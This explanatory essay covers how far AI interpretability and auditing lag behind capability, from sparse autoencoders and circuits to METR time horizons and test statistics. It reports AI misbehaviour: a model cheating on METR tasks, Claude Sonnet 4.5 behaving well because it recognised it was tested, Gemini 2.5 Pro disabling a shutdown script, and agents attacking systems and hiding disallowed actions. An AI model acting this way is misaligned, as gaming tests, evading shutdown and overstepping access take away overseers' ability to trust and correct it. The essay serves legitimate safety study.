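# The gap between AI capability and the ability to explain and audit what models learn

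## What it means to explain or audit what a model has learned

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text. Its core is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. Developers choose the layout of the network, the training text and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the error is low. Developers can therefore raise a model's *capability* (what it can do when someone sets it a task and it tries) without knowing how it does the task or what else it has learned. Researchers try to learn these things in two ways. *Interpretability* research explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it. An *audit* is a systematic search, by any method, for unwanted behaviour or aims in a model.

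### How training works

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from the AI company Anthropic, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model to see how it arrives at this answer.

In training, a model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really did come next. If "Austin" had a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The procedure then works out, for each weight *w*, how the error *L* would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

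new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the size of the step. Training repeats this update over an enormous body of text. Later rounds use the same kind of update with a different score, such as how well an answer matches what people prefer.

The error depends only on the output, so two networks that work differently inside can score equally well on this prompt. One might have memorised a sentence that links Dallas to Austin. Another might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas. Training keeps whatever lowers the error and doesn't record which method the network learned. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that result. A *learned behaviour* is a regularity that arises this way, without a programmer writing it in.

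Anyone who holds a model's weights can print out every one of them, along with every intermediate number the model computes, so the term "black box", which people often use for such models, is slightly misleading. But they lack a shorter description that a person could follow and check.

### The parts of a model, and the tools for reading them

A *neuron* is a small unit of the network that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through a simple function and sends on the output. A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

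A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. One feature might be that a text is about Texas. Researchers looking for a separate neuron for each feature have often found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also mentions an earlier example from an image model, a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

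The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, or patterns of activity across many neurons. "Texas" would be one pattern and "California" another, and they could share some neurons. This works as long as only a few features are active at any moment, because the patterns then seldom interfere. The hypothesis has critics. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread its main evidence, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

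If superposition does hold, someone has to pull the patterns apart. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, a list of activations **x** becomes

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is the strength with which that feature is active. Training penalises two things: the difference between the two sides, and the sum of the *f*s. The second penalty pushes most of the *f*s to zero. Starting from a layer of only 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features. A person, or another model, then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a name. The name is a guess, and the mathematics does not vouch for it.

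Lindsey and colleagues used a related method for the Dallas prompt. They trained 30 million features to stand in for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then grouped the features active on the prompt under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

An easier way to look for "Texas" is with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. Researchers could collect activations from many prompts, half of them about Texas, and train a probe to tell the halves apart. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about Texas, but the model may not use that information to produce its answer.

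*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it does. It gives evidence about whether the model uses the information those activations represent. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and noted which features stood for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

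A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out a piece of behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea in *Zoom In* (2020), where they wrote that one can find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying the connections between neurons. In the Dallas case, the circuit runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". This circuit only partly explains the model's answer, even for this one sentence, because Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operate alongside the two-step route.

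### Four claims about a model

People who say they "understand" a model or have "checked" it may mean very different things. The four claims below are listed roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

1. **The behaviour claim:** the model does X on these inputs.
2. **The mechanism claim:** this internal process causes X.
3. **The data claim:** this training data produced X.
4. **The absence claim:** the model has no hidden tendency to do Y.

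To support a claim about a model's behaviour, researchers run the model and count how often the behaviour occurs. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the count should cover repeated runs. It should also cover rewordings of the prompt. *Black-box methods*, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, are enough for this. The outputs include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The results apply only to the kinds of input tested, so a thousand correct answers about capital cities are little evidence of how the model handles a different sort of prompt.

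A mechanism claim calls for *white-box methods*, which use the weights or activations, and it calls for intervention as well as observation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence by a three-step ladder from the study of causation, and use a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

- Suppose certain activations predict whether the model will refuse. That is an association. It shows that one can read refusal off this layer, and leaves open whether the layer produces it, since something earlier in the network could drive both.
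- Suppose researchers change those activations and the refusal rate changes. That is an intervention, and it shows an effect under the conditions tested. It does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new trick for getting round refusals.
- Suppose someone asks which change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it in fact obeyed. That is a counterfactual question about a single case, and the answer need not carry over to any other prompt.

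Evidence from a lower step does not support a claim on a higher one, and Joshi and colleagues think interpretability papers often overlook this. They give the example of probes that predict a property accurately even though steering along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

The Dallas study meets this standard fairly well. Its map of features describes the stand-in, not Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues treated the map as a hypothesis and tested it on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing "say a capital" made it give words that were not capitals. Together with the Sacramento swap, these results are good evidence that a "Texas" step contributes to the answer. They don't show that the step is the only cause, and the shortcut suggests that it isn't.

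A much smaller model allowed a stricter test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found has two neurons near the input. One is active at any opening quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first signal to locate the quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit was sufficient for this task, because the model still did it when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. It was also necessary, because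 performance collapsed when they removed the circuit and left the rest alone.

A good claim about a mechanism can also predict behaviour nobody has observed yet. In another of these small models, Gao and colleagues found that the circuit for closing nested lists measures depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Longer lists should therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes. The model did make these mistakes on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar capability.

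The natural test of a data claim is to retrain the model without the suspect data, keep everything else the same, and see whether X disappears. To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku learned the Dallas shortcut from sentences that mention both cities, one would have to remove those sentences and repeat the training, ideally several times, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance. This is very expensive for a large model. The alternatives are to experiment on small models or to use *data attribution*, which estimates, without a full rerun, which training examples caused a behaviour.

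The data claim ranks above the mechanism claim because it takes more resources to establish, but one can know which training data caused a behavior without knowing the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The researchers knew what in training had caused this answer because they had put it there. Yet the features that represented reward-model flaws in general contributed only weakly to the answer. Features for other cooking topics, such as herbs, contributed more strongly, and training had apparently connected them directly to chocolate.

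The absence claim covers every input the model might ever receive, while the other three concern things researchers have already seen. Testing every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten tokens. The alternative is an explanation of the model complete enough to show that no part of it, alone or in combination with others, would produce Y, and nobody has such an explanation for a large language model.

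### Three meanings of "gap"

When people say that understanding lags behind capability, they may have any of three things in mind.

One form of the gap is a *time lag*, with researchers coming to understand a model some time after its release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it about five months later, in March 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the gap in this sense when he wrote in 2025 of a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Faster research or slower releases would shorten the lag.

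A *coverage gap* means that researchers have explained only part of the model, however much time they have had. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. Gao and colleagues explained the quotation-mark circuit completely, but each circuit they interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's work. Making their models sparser also made them easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the researchers expect that such sparse models will probably never match the most capable ones.

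Two leading teams have since moved away from the goal of full coverage. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason is a worry that black-box methods will catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

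The *assurance gap* is the absence claim again, seen from the auditor's side: no method can certify that a tendency isn't there. Some arithmetic shows why a clean result may be worth little. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden tendency, and let *d* be the chance that the audit would find it if it existed. Assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

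*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 25%, a clean audit lowers the probability only to about 7.7%. With *d* at 90%, it falls to about 1.1%. Lindsey and colleagues judged in 2025 that their own method was nearer the weak end of this range. They wrote that finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there was a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

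Progress on one gap may not help with the others. An audit that finishes before release has no time lag but may still cover very little. Explaining 95% of a model would be a major advance in coverage, but it would give no assurance if the tendency lay in the other 5%. The formula also depends on *d*, which researchers can measure directly only on models where they already know which tendency to look for.

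## How fast capability and understanding have advanced

To show that the gap is growing, we need to measure how fast both capability and understanding are advancing. The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks as quickly as they can. It measures how hard a task is by how long a person needs to do it.

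### The length of task a model can finish

For each model, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success *P* falls as the human time *t* goes up:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β were 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on a third of two-hour tasks and a quarter of three-hour tasks.

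METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour time horizon does not mean a model works alone for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people. Nor does it mean that a model has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

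In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon rises from about 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The growth rate depends a good deal on the starting date. The last column converts METR's doubling times into yearly growth.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
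| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. METR's older set of 170 tasks gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the two later periods, while the newer set of 228 gave 131 and 89. METR thinks the newer set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The figures for single models are even less precise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

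Outsiders have checked METR's statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) points out that tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are nearly equally difficult for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from models improving within this easier range.

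By the middle of 2026 the best models had also reached the top of METR's scale. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some of the tasks, and the result depended mostly on how those runs were counted. The horizon was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, about 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Its reviewers normally check suspicious runs by hand before it publishes a horizon, so even the capability score depends on a small audit.

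METR has since built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

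The trend is solid only for self-contained technical tasks that a computer can mark. METR itself found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. But even the slowest rate in the table is more than a threefold increase every year, and none of the criticisms comes close to eliminating that growth.

### No comparable measure for interpretability

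Interpretability does not seem to have a measure of progress like the time horizon. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, suggests that the US standards agency could start to develop standard metrics for the field, but says that even this might be premature. It also recommends that the government prefer more interpretable systems when it buys AI. This would require ranking companies' interpretability efforts, and the memo concedes that such a ranking is hard to define at present.

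The number of features found in language models rose more than 200-fold in under two years, faster than any rate in the table above. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features. By April 2025, Anthropic had found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, according to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*. This does not show that understanding grew 200-fold, because a bigger autoencoder yields more features whether or not anyone can use them. The total number of features in a model is also unknown. Amodei guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

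Another candidate is how accurately a sparse autoencoder reproduces a model's activations for a given number of active features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved this score, but later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was unclear how to interpret the score. A perfect score would be wonderful but is very unlikely. Nobody could say how much error was acceptable, or what else researchers could do if the error were somewhat smaller.

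The share of prompts that a method can explain would be a more useful measure. Lindsey and colleagues put it at about a quarter, but only for one method on one model in 2025. To measure a trend, someone would have to repeat the exercise on each new generation of models, with prompts that reflect what people use those models for and fixed rules for what counts as an explanation.

Researchers currently measure capability in hours of human work and understanding in features, percentages of prompts or impressions, so they cannot subtract one from the other. A statement such as "interpretability is five years behind" therefore usually gets its number from a forecast. For example, to argue that interpretability trails capability, the Federation of American Scientists' memo compares Amodei's bet of 5–10 years for reliably understanding models with another group's scenario, in which human-level AI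 could arrive as early as 2027. The difference between the two reflects what some well-informed people expected in 2025 rather than a measurement of the gap.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30–60 full-time equivalents work on "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies simple tools to immediate safety problems. Its entry *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100–200 are trying to work out a network's mechanisms in full. Adding the two could count people twice, since the researcher Lee Sharkey appears under both. The estimates are consistent with what Wiblin wrote when introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But understanding can advance slowly even when a field grows quickly, as DeepMind's year with sparse autoencoders shows.

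### Why capability can outrun explanation

Developers can improve a model without understanding why the training works, as long as they can score its outputs. To make a model better at writing code, for example, a company can have it attempt millions of programming problems, test its solutions, and adjust its weights to favour the ones that pass. This kind of training, *reinforcement learning*, has driven recent gains in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers in both. It is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction.

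Interpretability is mostly work of that second sort, because no program can check whether an explanation of a neural network is correct. In one of METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of an auditor's job. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. On this evidence, the models had become very good at the work that makes models more capable but were still poor at an important part of checking them.

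Researchers can try to score interpretability too. The DeepMind team now builds each project around a *proxy task*, a test with a clear result that stands in for the real goal. A team that wants to detect lying, for example, might measure how many lies its detector catches in a set of examples. The DeepMind team warns that a detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and miss every case of real strategic deception. Capability training has the same weakness, as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol shows. But a model that cheats on some tasks can still become much more capable, whereas a lie detector that has learned the wrong thing may be worse than none.

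The effect of unequal growth is easy to underestimate. The following is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model can do 100 units of things and auditors are able to examine 50 of them, so coverage is 50%. What models can do grows 4-fold a year, and what auditors can examine grows 2-fold. After one year the figures are 400 and 100, and coverage is 25%. After two years they are 1,600 and 200, and coverage is 12.5%. In general, coverage after *n* years is

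*c*ₙ = *c*₀ × (*a*/*m*)ⁿ

where *c*₀ is the coverage at the start, *a* is the yearly growth factor for auditors and *m* the one for models. The auditors in this example have done well: they can examine four times as much as they could two years before. Meanwhile the unexamined part has gone from 50 units to 1,400. "Interpretability is making rapid progress" and "interpretability is falling behind" would both be true, and people who quote one against the other may not disagree about any fact.

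Putting METR's growth rates into this formula would be a mistake, because a model that can finish tasks twice as long does not have twice as many tendencies to check. Short and long tasks may share some mechanisms, and a single explanation would then cover both. If models become good at interpretability research, auditors' reach might also grow much faster than it has so far, so *a* could jump. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, so *m* could rise as well.

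### What Amodei expected in April 2025

In his essay on interpretability, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

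Twenty months later, the forecast for AI looks accurate so far. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as artificial general intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". It added that models could not yet build their own successors without people, though they might soon. METR's judgement tasks also suggest that models still have some odd gaps in their abilities. But the forecast was for "as soon as 2026 or 2027", so there is another year for it to come true.

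The bet on an MRI runs to between 2030 and 2035, so nobody can settle it yet. The 2027 goal is closer and looks doubtful. On 1 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques to keep up, for instance ones based on interpretability. This is one person's remark and includes no figures, but Hubinger is better placed than almost anyone to know. Hubinger was still describing interpretability as something auditors need sixteen months after Amodei wrote of being "on the verge of cracking" it.

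In April 2025 Amodei wrote that models' unexpected behaviours had not "risen to major levels of concern", and that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings. He did not intend this as a forecast, but by December 2026 Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, could list cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Auditing also became harder, partly because of the volume of material. After agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the outside investigators had so much to read that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

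### Why two leading teams changed their plans

Google DeepMind's team changed its plans in December 2025, and Anthropic's did so a year later. The teams gave mixed reasons, and the changes were not simply an admission that full explanation has failed.

DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders partly because of poor results. The team had hoped that they would give an interpretable version of any activation, but felt it had learned little about whether they could in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper. It learned more once it tried concrete tasks. The researchers had predicted that a probe built on an autoencoder's features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Using autoencoders to make models forget particular knowledge also gave poor results. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought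 to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about. But they did not seem useful enough to justify the resources the field was putting into them.

The team also argued that simpler methods were producing results. Its post opens with an example from Anthropic, whose usual alignment tests found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising that it was being tested, known as *evaluation awareness*, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without a full account of the model, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than ordinary steering.

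In a second case, DeepMind's researchers needed no white-box method to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence for the explanation because the change had the predicted effect. But this approach depends on the chain of thought reflecting what the model is doing, which may not remain true.

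Anthropic's reasons have more to do with demand for interpretability. Lindsey writes that safety teams increasingly need it now to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, predict how training will shape a model, and find out what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. The expected weakening of black-box methods makes this need more urgent. These reasons don't imply that the old programme was going badly.

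The two changes don't clearly show that full explanation is behind schedule, because there was never much of a schedule apart from Amodei's dates. The DeepMind team described near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach" but said it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment. Nanda, one of the team's leading members, said in the July 2025 interview with Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. These judgements deserve to be taken seriously because they come from people who had good reason to want the programme to work. The disappointing tests of autoencoders support them, but those tests cover only one family of methods.

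Switching plans would make sense even if full explanation were on schedule. Suppose it will arrive in 2032 and very powerful AI in 2027. A researcher who mainly wants to prevent a disaster in 2027 should then work on something that will help by then, and the DeepMind team cited short timelines as part of its reasoning. So the changes of plan are fairly strong evidence that experts don't expect a full explanation soon enough. They are weaker evidence of whether one is possible, and little evidence of whether progress has fallen behind schedule.

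Some readers of DeepMind's post thought the change was a mistake. One argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked what would have become of Newton or Darwin if they had considered only projects likely to pay off within ten years. Another thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years and that the field had let one approach dominate for too long. The team accepts part of the first criticism. Its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do, and they want some of the field to continue it, but they think researchers already drift towards such work because they enjoy it. The critics have a point about the long run, because if the leading teams stop trying for a full explanation, the lack of one in 2032 will be weak evidence that it could not have been found.

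### Whether to slow down

The speed of capability research depends on many decisions by a few companies, although the discussion so far has treated it as given. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His emphasis was different in April 2025, when he called the technology's progress "inexorable" and mostly proposed speeding up interpretability.

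In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

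The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in this model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect can be this small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January will presumably use better methods than the one that would have started in November.

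Lifland expects more from *waiting periods*, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period. Using its model, the group estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60–90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay them by about two months and 3.5–5 months, respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and the group generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

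The two sides are partly measuring different things. Amodei's six weeks are extra time to work on one model before training it, and all six weeks count for that purpose. Lifland's few days are a change in the date at which AI becomes dangerous. The effect on the gap depends on how much auditors can do with the time and whether capability stands still while they do it. In the invented example above, freezing capability for six weeks would raise coverage from 25% to about 27%, and getting back to 50% would take a year-long freeze. A lasting change in either growth rate would do more than a single delay, so it may matter that, as one reader of Amodei's essay noted, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

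The main dispute is over how far a company or country can slow down by itself. In 2025 Amodei hoped that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they might use part of it to work on interpretability. In November 2026 he said that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which the American lead cannot provide, so he wants an early pause in AI research and an international agreement.

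They also differ on what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei favours letting the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap is more practical in one respect, because officials can count computing power, while Amodei's rule needs an agreed way to tell whether safety has kept pace.

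## What theory says tests and explanations can prove

The obvious way to check whether a model is safe enough for Amodei's rule is to test it many times and see whether it fails. Statistics can show exactly how much a result with no failures proves.

### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose a model mishandles a fraction *p* of the requests people send it, and testers draw *n* requests at random from the same stream. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean result would be very unlikely, so the testers can rule out any *p* that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest failure rate they can't rule out is the solution of

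(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three* in statistics, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. That still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses, and models in use handle billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A bound of one failure in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. Without further assumptions, nobody can get a tighter bound from the same test results.

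The same reasoning gives a value for *d*, the chance that an audit finds a tendency that exists. If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 requests, 10,000 random tests have only a 9.5% chance of catching it. Passing all of them would lower a 10% suspicion that the model has the behaviour to about 9.1%, by the earlier formula for clean audits.

The rule assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 prompts consist of 100 ideas, each worded 100 ways. If the model responds the same way to every wording of an idea, the testers have in effect run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

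It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Let *w* be the share of real requests that are of some kind the tests left out. The failure rate in use could then be as high as

(1 − *w*) × 3/*n* + *w*

With *w* at 1% and 10,000 clean tests, this is about 1.03%, or about ten million failures in a billion uses. More tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%. Attackers look for the kinds of request that testers left out, so *w* may be much higher for them than for ordinary users. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, it could behave differently in every real case. In that case *w* is 100%, and the clean tests put no limit on the failure rate.

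### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from the same queries if they measure how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request ten times may comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

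Suppose, as an invented example, that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the top 0.1% of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries. The top 0.01% should then reach 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, and the top 0.001% about 2%. So the most effective of 100,000 queries should succeed about once in 50 attempts, although the best test query succeeded only about once in 1,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest scores.

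They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasting from at most 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, because some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low gives developers a false sense of security.

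The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Here the queries were 100,000 different *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The forecast probability of the worst answer was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues caution that such answers might not reflect what a model does when it is free to write anything.

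The forecasts depend on the tail of the distribution keeping its shape. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from a thousand tests to a billion uses spans six orders. They did not study what happens when real queries differ from test queries. The method would also do little against a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase. Ordinary queries would give no near misses to extrapolate from, and someone who knew the phrase could trigger the behaviour every time.

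### Several explanations for one behaviour

A correct explanation of a model could improve on tests by predicting what the model does on untested inputs. But several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. *Identifiability* is the question of whether only one explanation fits.

Suppose a small network takes three values, *a*, *b* and *c*, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Its first layer copies the three values, and the later layers add them up and output 1 if the total is 1 or 3. Two researchers don't know how the network works. One thinks it checks whether *a* and *b* differ, then compares the result with *c*. The other thinks it compares *b* with *c* first, then compares the result with *a*. Both accounts predict the correct output for all eight combinations of values, so no black-box test can tell them apart.

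A common white-box test swaps activations between two runs. The first researcher believes that the copies of *a* and *b* together hold the result of the first comparison. To test this, they run the network on one input, replace those two copies with the values from another input, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. It does for all 64 pairs of inputs. The second researcher does the same with the copies of *b* and *c* and also gets a perfect score. Both are wrong, because the network adds up all three switches at once and never compares two of them.

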